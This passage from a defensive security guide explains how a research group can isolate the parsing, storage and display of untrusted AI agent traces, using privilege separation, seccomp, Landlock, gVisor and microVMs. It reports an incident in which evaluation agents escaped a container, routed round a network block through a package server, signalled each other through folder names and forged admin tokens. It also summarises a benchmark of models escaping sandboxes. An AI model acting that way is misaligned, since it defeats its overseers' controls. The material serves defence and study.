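*下載 dataset 的那一刻，你其實已經在執行第三方程式* (ryanvale, 2026), a practitioner's Chinese-language post about the Hugging Face attack, gives a similar list: a disposable worker for each job, a read-only system image, access to only that job's folders, no administrator identity in the cluster, and no network by default. It also suggests asking, for every step that handles a file, who supplied the code, which worker runs it, which files and identities it can read, and where it can connect.

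### Privileges for the five stages

Those questions have different answers at each stage of a trace's journey.

| Stage | Needs | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | A connection to the sender's server, the key for that download, a folder to put files in | The project folder, all other keys, any code that unpacks or decodes |
| Parsing | One open log, one output pipe, limited memory and time | Network, credentials, inherited environment, child processes, lasting storage |
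| Storing | Records that the broker has checked, permission to add them to one database | The original files, the internet, the group's own results |
| Displaying | Permission to read that database, a way to reach the analyst's screen | Permission to change records, outgoing connections, keys, the project folder |
| Summarising | Permission to read chosen records, one model provider's address and key, a separate place for answers | Permission to change records, all other addresses, the original files |

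Unpacking an archive belongs with parsing, although it usually happens when the archive arrives. The program that unpacks it has to decompress untrusted data and interpret untrusted file names, so it shouldn't also have a network connection.

Reviewers will want to correct scores in the viewer, which would require giving it write permission. Instead, a separate command can store the corrections in their own table, alongside the original scores. The viewer can then stay read-only, and a bug in how it displays a trace can't alter the record.

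Summarising is the hardest stage to isolate, because the same process reads hostile text and has an API key and an internet connection. If the group runs the model on its own hardware, it can remove both the key and the connection. Otherwise, it can at least use a key that has a low spending limit and gives access to nothing else.

A single program that performs all five stages needs everything in the middle column at once, so a fault in its image decoder could expose the provider's key. Limiting each stage to what the table lists for it only works if each stage runs as a separate process.

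### Programs that already work this way

Programmers call this division privilege separation. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) explained in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* how they applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers over a network. The OpenSSH server needs the highest privileges, partly because it must start sessions under other people's accounts. It must also read messages from anyone who connects, before it knows who they are. Without privilege separation, a fault in the code that reads those messages could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

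Provos and colleagues split the server into a privileged process, the monitor, and a child process that handles the network messages. Before the child reads anything, it moves into an empty directory where it can't create files and switches to user and group IDs that nothing else uses. When it needs something done with special privileges, it sends the monitor a request.

The monitor has a table of the requests it allows at each point in the login, and it allows some of them only once. If the child sends any other request, the monitor stops. The choice of allowed requests matters as much as the split, because an attacker who controls the child can send any of them. For example, the server proves its identity with a private key, and the child can request that the monitor sign a message with the key but can't request the key itself.

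The same design includes passing an open file to a process that isn't allowed to open it. A trace parser can be even simpler than OpenSSH's child process, because it needs nothing else once it has its file. If a log refers to a second file, as the HDF5 dataset did, the parser has no way to request it.

OpenSSH's developers are still changing how they isolate its code. In April 2025, *release 10.0* moved the login code into a separate program, so it no longer shares memory with the code that handles the rest of the connection. In August 2026, *release 10.5* began checking whether a key's type is on the allowed list before parsing the key instead of afterward, so strangers can no longer reach some of the parsing code.

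Wireshark is closer to a trace viewer. It shows recorded network traffic, and each of its many dissectors parses one kind of message. Recording the traffic requires special privileges, but displaying it does not. Wireshark's developers discussed splitting these roles in 2005, and Wireshark's *Privilege Separation* notes that most of the program's security faults had been in the dissectors. The developers moved recording into a program called dumpcap. Combs (2010), who created Wireshark, explains that dumpcap is tiny compared with the rest of Wireshark and much safer to run with full privileges. The packaging notes for a later version warn that Wireshark has over two million lines of source code and that nobody should run them as root, the account with full privileges.

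According to Wireshark's *Capturing packets*, the dissectors and the interface run with normal user privileges, which protects the machine better than the person using it. On Ana's computer, those privileges would still expose the group's keys and source code. The 2005 proposal would have gone further by running dissection under an unprivileged account, possibly confined to one directory. A trace viewer needs this further separation because Ana doesn't need root access to use it, and the files she has to protect can be reached without root.

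Apple made such a split in 2020, when iPhones began passing incoming iMessages to BlastDoor, a tightly sandboxed process written mostly in Swift, a memory-safe language. BlastDoor unpacks and parses each message, then passes the result to other processes. In 2021, the spyware company NSO Group got around it with a PDF named as a GIF. A process outside BlastDoor handled GIFs and chose a decoder based on the file's contents, so it opened the file as a PDF. Apple later moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor. A group that isolates its log parser can make the same mistake by leaving a thumbnail generator or search indexer outside the sandbox.

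Dangerzone, a tool for journalists who receive documents from strangers, opens each document in a sandbox without a network and turns each page into an image. Only the raw pixels leave the sandbox, and Dangerzone builds a new PDF from them. This removes any script or hidden link in the original, along with the selectable text, unless the user turns on text recognition. Losing the text would usually be unacceptable for traces, because analysts need to search it. But a worker can still return images inside a trace as pixels.

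### Chromium's Rule of 2

The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, have a short test for when such a split is necessary. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which Willison dates to 2019, lists three properties and allows any piece of code to have at most two of them:

- it handles untrustworthy input
- it is written in a language without memory safety, such as C or C++
- it runs with high privilege

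A log viewer handles untrustworthy input. It also has high privilege as Chromium defines it, because it runs under a person's account and can do anything that person can do. Whether it passes therefore depends on the language it is written in. Chromium counts Python as memory-safe, so a viewer written purely in Python would pass.

Few viewers are pure Python, though, because they rely on C libraries to read compressed files and images. Chromium counts a wrapper around such a library as unsafe, even if programmers call it from a safe language. Its example is an Android image class that is called from Java but implemented in C++. A viewer that decodes a stranger's images through a C library, under Ana's account, has all three properties and fails.

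A viewer that passes Chromium's rule could still be dangerous. Xinference evaluated model output as Python code, and Langfuse's faulty worker was written in JavaScript, both of which count as memory-safe languages. Chromium's developers aimed the rule at memory errors because those dominated their records. In March 2019, only about 5 of the browser's 130 public critical faults had some other obvious cause. Trace tools have mostly had other kinds of fault, so a stricter rule suits them better. Code that reads untrusted traces should never have high privilege, whatever language it is written in.

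Chromium also allows code to pass if it can prove cryptographically that its input comes from a trustworthy organisation. That proof isn't enough for traces. If the sender signed all 500 logs, the group would know that nobody had altered them since, but much of the text would still have come from the agents and the websites they visited.

### What the broker accepts

Isolation can fail when the worker returns results to the broker, which has privileges the worker lacks. An attacker who takes over the worker through a hostile log also controls everything the worker sends, so the broker has to treat each result as if it came from the attacker.

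Chromium recommends parsing complicated input in a sandboxed process, which extracts the information the program needs and sends it in a simple message of a fixed type. The privileged process reads only that message. The values in it still aren't necessarily trustworthy. For example, a correctly formatted file path can point outside the folder it should stay in.

The message for traces can be very plain. The limits in this example are starting points that a group would adjust to fit its own logs.

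| Field | What the worker may send | What the broker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trace number | A whole number | It is the current trace or the next one |
| Kind | A code for prompt, reasoning text, tool call, tool result, metadata or score | The code is on the list |
| Position | A whole number | It is one higher than the last |
| Text | Up to 1 megabyte | The length, before reading it; the character encoding, afterwards |
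| Score | A number from 0 to 1, only in a score record | It is in range, and the trace has no score yet |
| Cut | Yes or no | It is one of those two values |

Each message starts with its length and type, much like the requests in OpenSSH. The broker can reject a message that is too long before allocating memory for it, and a message of unknown type before reading the rest. It also limits the number of messages and their total size, since a million valid messages could fill the disk.

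Tool arguments and metadata arrive as text. The broker never expands them into nested objects, so an `lc` key or a reserved JavaScript name remains text. As a result, the group can't directly search for every trace in which a certain nested argument was true, but it can add a field for any argument it needs often.

The broker must not rebuild program objects from a worker's reply. This mistake is easy to make in Python because its standard tools for dividing work among processes normally return results in the pickle format. A programmer who used them with default settings would build a sandbox and then have the broker load a pickle that came from inside it. The agents at OpenAI used a similar weakness in the package server, which rebuilt objects from an uploaded Ruby package before checking that this was safe.

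Error messages need the same care, because a worker's error text can contain anything, including the codes that control a terminal. The worker should send an error number instead, and the broker can look up the explanation in its own list.

The broker should record which file it handed to the worker, when it did so and which version of the parser it started, along with a fingerprint it computes from the file. It adds these details to the results itself instead of accepting them from the worker, so a compromised worker can't attribute its results to a different log.

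### A design for the 500 logs

Suppose Ana's group applies all this to its archive. Ana downloads the archive into a new folder outside the project, with no `.env` file in that folder or any folder above it. The download program doesn't open the archive.

**Unpacking.** The broker starts a worker and gives it the archive. The worker decompresses the files and sends them back one at a time through the pipe, each with its size. The broker saves them as `001` to `500`, because a name from the archive could point outside the folder. It keeps the original names as text. It accepts only ordinary files, not links, and stops if it receives more than 500 files or if their total size passes a limit, such as 200 gigabytes.

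**Parsing.** The broker starts a new worker for each log and passes it only that file. The group might allow each worker 4 gigabytes of memory and ten minutes, since legitimate logs can be large and a good parser reads them in pieces. When the worker finishes or reaches a limit, the broker ends it and deletes its temporary folder.

The broker checks each message as it arrives and holds them all back until the log is complete. If a message breaks a rule, the broker ends the worker and marks the log as rejected. It doesn't repair the message or keep the earlier ones, because a worker that sends an impossible value may already have sent false values.

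A separate program stores the accepted records in a database for only this archive's traces. The group keeps its own results in a different database. After all the logs are processed, the group makes the archive database read-only for every account that the viewer and the scanners use.

**Reading.** Inspect View opens log files rather than databases, so the storing program also writes a new log for each original. It writes these logs in Inspect's plain-text format, using only the checked values. Ana opens the new logs in a viewer that runs under its own account, without the project's keys. A scanner that calls a language model runs as another process, with one key, and saves its answers in a separate table.

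The broker keeps a list of all 500 logs, with a result for each. If 488 are complete, seven ran out of memory and five broke a rule, the group can see that twelve are missing and why. It can try the seven again with more memory. Opening a failed log directly in the ordinary viewer to see what's wrong with it is dangerous. A log that fails in the sandbox deserves more suspicion than the others, and an attacker could make it fail so that someone will open it in the ordinary viewer.

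This design takes some work, mostly writing the broker and converting the checked values back into Inspect's format. A group that opens one archive a year may only need to run the whole viewer in a sandbox on a spare machine with no keys and no network. This protects the group's keys and its own results, but it doesn't separate the stages, so a hostile log could still change how the other logs appear.

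### What a compromised worker could still do

An attacker who takes control of a worker finds no keys to steal and no connection to send them through, but can still falsify the worker's output. The attacker could change a failure to a success, leave out a tool call or invent reasoning, and the output would still fit the broker's rules. The group can catch some of these changes by parsing a sample of the logs again, with a different parser in a different worker, and comparing the results. This won't catch false information that was already in the log, because both parsers will return it.

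The text the worker returns can also carry an attack on a later stage, such as markup aimed at the browser or instructions aimed at a summarising model. The broker checks the text's length and encoding but can't check its meaning. The worker can use up all its allotted memory and time, which slows the job down. It can also look for a fault in the broker's small message reader, or in the kernel, which it has to call even to read its file.

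The other damage a compromised worker can do depends on how many traces it handles. If one worker handles 50 logs in a row and the third is hostile, the attacker can read the remaining 47 and falsify their results. The first two are also at risk, because their contents may still be in memory and the broker may not have accepted their results yet. An attacker could use this to improve one model's scores without touching that model's logs.

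The obvious answer is to use more workers, but each one takes time to start. The next table assumes 20 traces per log, a startup time of half a second per worker, and up to eight workers running at once.

| One worker for each | Workers | Time spent starting them | Traces that one hostile trace can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 50 logs | 10 | About 1 second | 1,000 |
| Log | 500 | About 30 seconds | 20 |
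| Trace | 10,500 | About 11 minutes | 1, unless it attacks the splitting step |

The last row includes 500 extra workers to split the logs into traces. Each opens a whole log, so a hostile trace that exploits a fault at this step can affect all 20 traces in that log. Isolating each trace therefore gives less protection than you would expect from the numbers. It makes most sense when the splitting is simple and the danger is in later steps, such as decoding images.

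Batching puts more logs in doubt when several are hostile. If twelve hostile logs were scattered at random among ten batches of 50, about seven of the batches would contain at least one, and the group would have reason to doubt around 360 of its 500 logs. An attacker who could choose the order could reach all ten batches with ten hostile logs. With one worker per log, only the twelve hostile logs would be in doubt.

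One worker per log is a sensible default for Ana's group, since it adds only half a minute. Batches are easier to justify when workers are slow to start or the archive holds millions of short traces. Grouping the logs in those batches by model and task helps, because a hostile log then mostly endangers others from the same source.

The broker also has to start a new worker for each job. Many systems save time by keeping a pool of workers running and giving each one a new job when it finishes the last. Such a worker may process the whole archive before it stops, even if each job is small, and an attacker who takes it over stays until then. The control script at Hugging Face was useful only because the workers kept running.

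## Containers, virtual machines and other ways to enforce the limits

If an attacker uses a hostile log to take over one of the workers in Ana's design, the attacker's code may try to open `/home/ana/project/.env`, the file with the group's API keys. Linux, macOS and several add-on programs can block that attempt. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts these protections by where the boundary lies, which can be inside the kernel that the worker shares with the rest of the machine, inside a language runtime, or around a separate kernel. The boundary's location determines which other software must be free of faults to keep the attacker from opening the file.

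### Accounts, namespaces and containers

A separate user account is the oldest of these protections. If the worker runs under its own account and only Ana's account may read `.env`, the kernel stops the worker from reading it. This adds no runtime overhead, but it relies on every file having the right permissions. Many Linux systems let all accounts read a new file by default, so the worker might still be able to read a settings file that Ana created in a hurry. The worker also keeps its network access and can call any kernel function that an ordinary user can.

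A namespace gives a process its own version of one part of the system, such as the file tree, the network connections or the list of running programs. Containers combine namespaces with control groups, or cgroups, which cap memory and processor time. In a container that holds only the parser and its libraries, `/home/ana/project/.env` doesn't exist, so its permissions no longer matter. If the container's network namespace is empty, the parser also has no network connection to send anything through.

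People often undo this protection by mounting the whole project folder in the container so that the tool inside can read the logs. This also exposes any keys stored in the folder. Even a well-configured container shares the host's kernel, which maintains the namespaces, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can bypass the namespaces.

### System-call filters and file rules

A system call is a process's request to the kernel. Seccomp, a Linux feature, checks each call against a filter that the process can't remove. The filter receives the type of call and its numeric arguments. When a process opens a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. Seccomp can therefore block all attempts to open files, but it can't block only attempts to open `.env`.

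Being unable to open files would break most programs, but it suits a trace parser well because the broker hands over the log already open and the parser can load its libraries at the start. The worker then installs a filter that allows it only to read the log, write to its pipe, manage its memory and exit. From then on, any attempt to open a file fails, including the attempt to open `.env`. Some parsers load an image decoder only when they reach the first image, so the worker has to load all its decoders before installing the filter.

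Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, observe that established sandboxing methods enforce fixed rules of this sort well. They consider such rules a poor fit for agents' tools, whose needs change with each task, and expect users to switch off a blanket restriction that gets in their way. A parser needs the same few resources for every log, so Ana has no reason to switch off its restrictions.

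Landlock, another part of Linux, can restrict access to files by path. A process can use it without administrator rights to give up access it would otherwise have. Ana's worker could keep read access only to the library folder, and the kernel would then block it from opening `.env` even if it ran under Ana's own account.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox built from Landlock and seccomp. A supervising program can decide whether to allow some system calls, but Landlock checks the file paths. Otherwise, after the supervisor read a file's name from the worker's memory and approved it, another thread in the worker could change the name before the kernel read it again.

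The sandbox requires Linux 6.12 or later and refuses to start on older kernels, which lack some of Landlock's rules. If it ran without those rules, it would look just as safe to the user despite the missing protection.

Landlock can restrict TCP but not UDP, which carries most DNS lookups. A worker confined by Landlock alone could therefore leak data through the names it looks up, as in the ChatGPT case. An empty network namespace, or a seccomp rule against creating network sockets, prevents this. Cgroups are still useful for stopping decompression bombs. Wang and Zheng's sandbox counts the memory a program requests, but they advise cgroups for programs that deliberately try to exhaust the kernel's memory.

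Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that uses namespaces to give a single command its own file tree. *sandbubble* (Stowers, 2026) uses it to run Python code with read-only system folders, one shared folder and an empty temporary file tree for everything else. It also applies AppArmor, which sets access rules for individual programs. The attempt to read `.env` would fail because the sandbox would contain no such file. *sandbubble* leaves the network on by default and sets no limits on memory or processor time, and Stowers warns that a new kernel flaw would defeat the sandbox. Stowers recommends it for an organisation's own agent code but advises something stronger for hostile public input, a category that fits a stranger's logs.

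On macOS, Seatbelt can deny access to `.env` under a written policy that the kernel enforces. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but thinks Seatbelt is harder to rank because its rank depends on which attacks one considers.

### gVisor and microVMs

Two further designs put a second kernel between the worker and the host.

gVisor, which Google developed, is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two parts. The Sentry, written largely in the memory-safe language Go, receives the worker's system calls and carries out much of Linux's work itself. The Gofer handles files. When the attacker's code tries to open `.env`, the Sentry searches the container's own file tree, and the Gofer can supply only files that someone has shared with the container.

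In gVisor, the worker cannot reach many flaws in the host's kernel, because the Sentry handles the system calls that would trigger them. The Sentry still makes some calls to the host's kernel, so an attacker who took over the Sentry could look for a flaw in that kernel. gVisor also runs fewer programs than Docker because it lacks some system calls, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

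A microVM has its own Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features isolate it from the host. The worker's virtual disk contains the parser and one log, but not `.env`, so an attacker who becomes root in the microVM and takes over its kernel still won't find the file there. Reaching Ana's copy would take a second flaw, either in the program that runs the virtual machine or in the host kernel's support for it.

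*From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) cites escapes through such flaws in the imitation graphics and network cards of QEMU, a program that runs conventional virtual machines. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda service, imitates far fewer devices. According to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026), it keeps a disk and a network card but drops USB, PCI and GPU support. Ana's group can leave out the network card as well.

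A microVM requires one change to the group's design. The broker can't pass an open file to a process on a different kernel, so it attaches the log as a read-only disk and receives the results through a virtual socket, a direct channel between the host and the microVM.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format that a runtime translates for the processor. A module can use only the memory and call only the functions that the runtime provides. *Kirin* (2026) describes this as a capability-based model that works entirely outside the kernel. Ana's group could give a parser one function to read the log and another to return records. The attacker's code would then have no function to open a path, and an image decoder that wrote past the end of its buffer would damage only the module's own memory.

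The WebAssembly runtime is an ordinary process that runs under a user account and can see the file system. If it translates an instruction wrongly, a module may be able to escape the sandbox and use whatever that process can reach, so the process needs its own restrictions. WebAssembly also suits some programs better than others. Compiling a single image decoder is much easier than moving Inspect's log reader. The log reader is written in Python, so the group would have to run the Python interpreter and all its C libraries as WebAssembly.

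### What a stronger boundary costs

*Nanvix* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. It introduces a new operating system for short cloud jobs and measures its competitors on a 20-core server. A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine that has already started, which the server can resume instead of booting a new one. The two middle columns apply the measured start-up times to Ana's archive, with eight workers running at once.

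| Boundary | Median start-up | 500 logs | 10,500 workers, for one per trace | Most starts per second | Memory in use at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds | 4,310 | 553 MB |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | 4 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 43 | 382 MB |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 10 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 8.6 | 151 MB |
| Firecracker, freshly booted | 1,055 ms | 66 seconds | 23 minutes | 43 | 2,211 MB |

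The start-up times include setting up a network connection and answering a first web request, neither of which a parser needs. The rates come from a separate test with bursts of requests, and they don't always match the start-up columns. At gVisor's rate, starting 500 workers would take about a minute instead of ten seconds. At the rate for freshly booted Firecracker, it would take about 12 seconds instead of 66, because the test ran more than eight at a time.

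Other measurements of startup time differ because people count different steps as part of startup. Wang and Zheng list about 6 milliseconds for their own sandbox, 30 for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. Docker probably spends much of that time on preparation around the container. runc, which creates the container itself, took about 65 milliseconds in *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026).

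Once a worker is running, the differences are smaller. In the *Nanvix* tests, a small web request and its reply took 0.12 milliseconds with an ordinary process, 0.24 with Firecracker and 0.39 with gVisor. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which containers often computed at nearly full speed, while the overhead of virtual machines was small in some studies and depended on the job in others. Parsing a log is mostly decompression and computing, so isolation should not slow it down much. A parser that makes thousands of tiny reads would slow down more in gVisor, but reading larger pieces at a time would fix that.

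WebAssembly also adds overhead. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) measured a small control program for mobile networks. The program needed 29% more processing in WebAssembly and 65% more in a container than it did with no sandbox. Both roughly tripled its memory use, from under 10 megabytes.

MicroVMs boot quickly enough and use little enough memory to be practical for opening logs. Wang and Zheng reject containers and microVMs for coding agents because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute while a person waits. Ana's group starts one worker per log, and a log of several gigabytes takes far longer to read than a microVM takes to boot. In the *Nanvix* test, all the freshly booted Firecracker microVMs together used about half of the 4 gigabytes the group allows a single worker.

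Snapshots make it practical to run even one microVM per trace. *Readie* (2026) speeds up code sandboxes by keeping a set of small snapshots with different libraries preloaded and choosing one that fits each job. Ana's workers all load the same parser, so one snapshot is enough. The group has to take it before any log or key enters the machine, because every later worker will start with a copy of whatever was in memory.

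A microVM needs a computer that supports virtualisation. Some rented cloud machines are themselves virtual and don't offer that support, so gVisor is the next best choice on them.

### Tools that need a GPU

Parsing doesn't need a GPU, but running a summarising model on the group's own hardware usually does. Firecracker can't provide a GPU, but a container can use one if the group gives it access to the host's GPU driver. The driver is a large body of code inside the host's kernel, and programs control it through a general-purpose system call with many driver-specific commands, so these calls are hard to filter.

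OSV's *OESA-2026-2930* records a flaw in AMD's Linux driver. One function wrote a fixed amount of data without checking that the buffer was large enough, so an unprivileged program could overwrite kernel memory and possibly gain higher privileges. A container with access to that driver would have offered little protection against this flaw.

The group could instead use a conventional virtual machine that takes over the whole GPU. This keeps the worker away from the host's driver, but the machine starts more slowly, has more emulated devices and prevents anything else from using the GPU while it runs. In either case, the parser should stay in its own microVM with no GPU. The model's process then receives only text that the broker has checked, and a hostile image or archive never reaches a process that can call the driver.

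### Escapes from containers and virtual machines

The agents that broke into Hugging Face also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July 2026, they found that the Linux kernel under one of OpenAI's containers had a known flaw. According to OpenAI, they fetched a published exploit, adapted it to the machine, escaped the container and became root on its host. They then moved to connected systems.

The flaw was in the kernel's code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. The kernel reserved too little memory for certain outgoing data and wrote past the end of that memory (SentinelOne, *CVE-2026-53362*). SIRP's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) dates the flaw's publication to 4 July, so OpenAI had 15 days to install a fix before the agents used the flaw. On 27 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Corgea, 2026).

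A seccomp filter that forbids creating sockets would have stopped a parser from reaching this code. Removing its network connection might not have been enough, because a process in an empty network namespace can still create a socket and run the kernel's networking code. In a microVM, the exploit could have given the agents root in the microVM's own small kernel, but they would have needed another flaw to reach the host.

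OpenAI responded on 20 July by requiring every job in that research environment to run in a microVM, and at first it blocked all outbound network access from those jobs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also extends the stronger sandboxes to software that an attacker could compromise while it processes model outputs. Ana's log viewer is this kind of software.

Containers can also fail because of the program that creates them. Docker and Kubernetes commonly use runc, and in November 2025 Sarai announced three flaws in it (*runc container breakouts via procfs writes*). Each let a container bypass runc's restrictions on writing to files that control the kernel. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces one flaw to an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw. AhnLab's *RUNC Security Update Advisory* lists runc 1.2.7, 1.3.2 and all earlier versions as affected.

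According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), an attacker exploits these flaws by starting a container with specially chosen mount settings, which can come from a Dockerfile (the instructions for building a container). A group that writes its own settings is much less exposed. The risk returns if someone rebuilds an agent's environment from a Dockerfile that arrived with the traces, a natural step when trying to reproduce a failure.

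*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that test how well AI models can escape from containers. In each task, a model works inside a container with a deliberate weakness and tries to read a file on the host, which is itself a virtual machine. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts. In the first round, no model solved any of the hardest tasks, and many attempts cost about a dollar each. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded at least once on all 18 tasks, and all its failed attempts ended with the sandbox crashing.

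Every container in the test had a known vulnerability, so these results don't show that a model can escape from a patched, carefully configured one. The models also had a command line and plenty of time to experiment. An attacker who writes a hostile log gets one attempt per worker and, with no network, can't learn why an attempt failed. But the attacker can prepare the exploit in advance, and the group can't be sure that its own containers have no vulnerabilities. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and to use containers inside it to remove further privileges.

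Virtual machines need patches too. *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026) reviews 481 kernel flaws published in July 2026. Sultan judged that none called for an emergency update in general, but one allowed a guest to become root on its host. It affected machines that run untrusted guests under SEV-SNP, an AMD feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory. Most kernel flaws don't matter for a given machine, so a long list of them is weak evidence that a particular boundary is unsafe, but the group has to check whether any of them does matter.

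User namespaces are a more doubtful remedy. They let a process be root inside a container without special rights outside it, and rootless Docker depends on them. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that they may make matters worse when the problem is kernel flaws. A process that is root in its own namespace can use parts of the kernel that Linux normally reserves for administrators, and those parts have flaws too. The group can get the benefit and avoid most of the risk if the broker sets up the namespace and the worker's filter then blocks the creation of new ones.

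### Processor side channels

Two programs with no permission to communicate may still share a processor and its caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. A side channel is a way to infer a secret from a program's effects on such shared parts. *dfence* (2026) explains the Spectre attack, which exploits the way a processor predicts which instructions come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the data it accessed remain in the cache. An attacker can train the processor to predict wrongly, so that a victim program accesses data in a pattern that depends on a secret, and then recover the secret by timing memory accesses.

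Memory that the operating system shares can also leak information. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* examines the page cache, where the host keeps recently read parts of files, and reports leakage across containers and virtual machines. gVisor doesn't necessarily prevent this, because it can handle the system calls without making a private copy of the files. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that ordinary containers slowed down when their neighbours used a lot of memory, because they waited for the same locks in the kernel. Firecracker's microVMs didn't slow down in this way once they had started.

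For Ana's worker, these channels are a minor risk. An attacker would first have to take over the parser, then extract a secret through faint timing differences within the worker's ten-minute limit, and then send it out. The worker can send data only through the pipe to the broker, so a stolen key would end up as odd text in the group's own database. Attacks that rely on a clock on another machine, the subject of *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), aren't possible because the worker has no network.

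The risk grows if the group publishes the parsed records or sends them back to the logs' author, because any key hidden in the records would be shared too. The simplest precaution is to process logs from outside the group on a machine that holds no valuable keys.

### When an allowed service undoes a network block

In the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access. They could install the software packages a task needed from Artifactory, an internal server that stored packages and could reach the internet to download them. The agents' permitted connection to Artifactory gave them three things the network block was meant to deny them.

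The first was a way to reach the internet. By 26 May, agents had found how to make Artifactory send requests to other sites for them. OpenAI rebuilt the server after an outage in early July and blocked the vulnerable functions, but on 8 July the agents got online again through different functions. The next day, an agent that had gained root access to the virtual machine containing its sandbox tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls correctly refused the connection, and the agent went through Artifactory instead.

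Agents also used Artifactory to exchange messages. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking others to upload it. This took no hacking, because all the agents shared a password and had permission to write. After the rebuild, they spelled out messages in folder names. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used in this way.

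Finally, earlier agents had left material for Artifactory's signing key and code for forging login tokens in a part of its cache that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found both still there and used them to make themselves administrators again.

Agents also planted a false entry in the cache. Artifactory interpreted one request in two ways, so it fetched a container image from an account the agents controlled and stored it under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no sign that any system ran it. Isolating every job in its own microVM would not have prevented this, since a job that requested the trusted image would have received the false one inside its sandbox.

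UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* treats protecting the host and controlling the network as separate problems, and the Artifactory episode supports separating them. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment, and its new design has two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.

Ana's parsers need no such service because the group installs their packages once, when it builds the read-only system image. The danger comes from conveniences that someone adds later, such as a shared folder of decoded pictures that saves decoding them twice. If workers can write to that folder, one hostile log can cause a worker to leave files there for the next worker to open.

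The summarising process does need one outside service, the model provider, but a rule that allows only the provider's address can still let text reach an attacker. Wang and Zheng point out that different customers' services can share one permitted address. Code in the process could also use the attacker's own API key to send text to the attacker's account with the same provider. A small proxy outside the sandbox can prevent this by forwarding only one type of request and adding the group's key itself, so the process inside never holds a key.

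### Testing the boundary

A limit set in a configuration file may not be enforced, and the surest way to find out is to try each forbidden action from inside the sandbox. Stowers's sandbox includes checks that do this. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* runs in any sandbox and reports which files, sockets and other resources it can reach. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which checks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access in a framework for testing AI models.

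Ana's group could write most of its own tests in an afternoon. The broker should start the test program exactly as it starts a parser, with the same account, filter and disk.

| Action tried inside the worker | What should happen | How the test could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Open a decoy `.env` in the project folder | An error and no contents | The path contains a typing mistake |
| List the environment variables | Only the fixed values appear | The tester's own account had no keys to inherit |
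| Connect to a test server by its numeric address | The server records no contact | The test used a name, and only the name lookup failed |
| Look up a name on a DNS server the group controls | No query arrives | The test watched only web traffic |
| Contact the cloud metadata service and the host's own services | No reply | Nothing was running at that address |
| Create a network socket or start another program | The filter refuses | The program to be started wasn't on the disk |
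| Use 5 gigabytes of memory | The worker dies and the broker carries on | The program reserved the memory without filling it |
| Write a file, then search for it from the next worker | The file is gone | The second test ran on a different machine |

Most of the mistakes in the last column make a test fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox, so the sandbox appears to work when it may not. To catch them, the group should first run each test outside the sandbox, where it should succeed. It should also check the results from outside the sandbox wherever it can, for instance in the test server's records. ControlPlane notes that its tool doesn't handle an agent that intercepts and rewrites the report, and its quick mode skips folders that might contain an open socket.

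The tests have to run again after every change to the settings, the system image, the kernel or the sandbox software. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looked relevant to security. It is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its boundaries. For a small group, it is enough for the broker to run the tests before it opens each archive, and to open no logs if a test fails.

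A fixed list covers only the actions that someone thought of. Marchand and colleagues designed each of their tasks around one known weakness, but the models still found four unintended routes. Two of these used default login details that the testers had left on the virtual machine hosting the container.

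## Displaying a trace safely in a browser, terminal or notebook

Even if the parser in Ana's worker has no faults and the broker has stored every record unchanged, the text can still have effects when Ana views it, because browsers, terminals and notebooks treat some characters as instructions. Those characters differ between displays. For example, a browser switches to bold when it reads `<b>`, while a terminal prints the tag as text. The group therefore can't clean the text once, on arrival, for every display. Each display has to neutralise the characters it would otherwise treat as instructions.

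Confining the viewer's process doesn't protect the browser that displays its pages. Ana can run the viewer in a microVM with no internet connection, but her browser runs on her own computer, which has a connection and holds her logins to other sites.

### How a trace field becomes part of a web page

An error message can turn from text into markup in three steps:

1. One of the agent's tools fails and returns an error message that contains an HTML tag. In the group's database, the tag is a row of ordinary characters.
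2. Ana clicks on the trace, and the viewer's server sends the message to the browser as a JSON string. It is still text.
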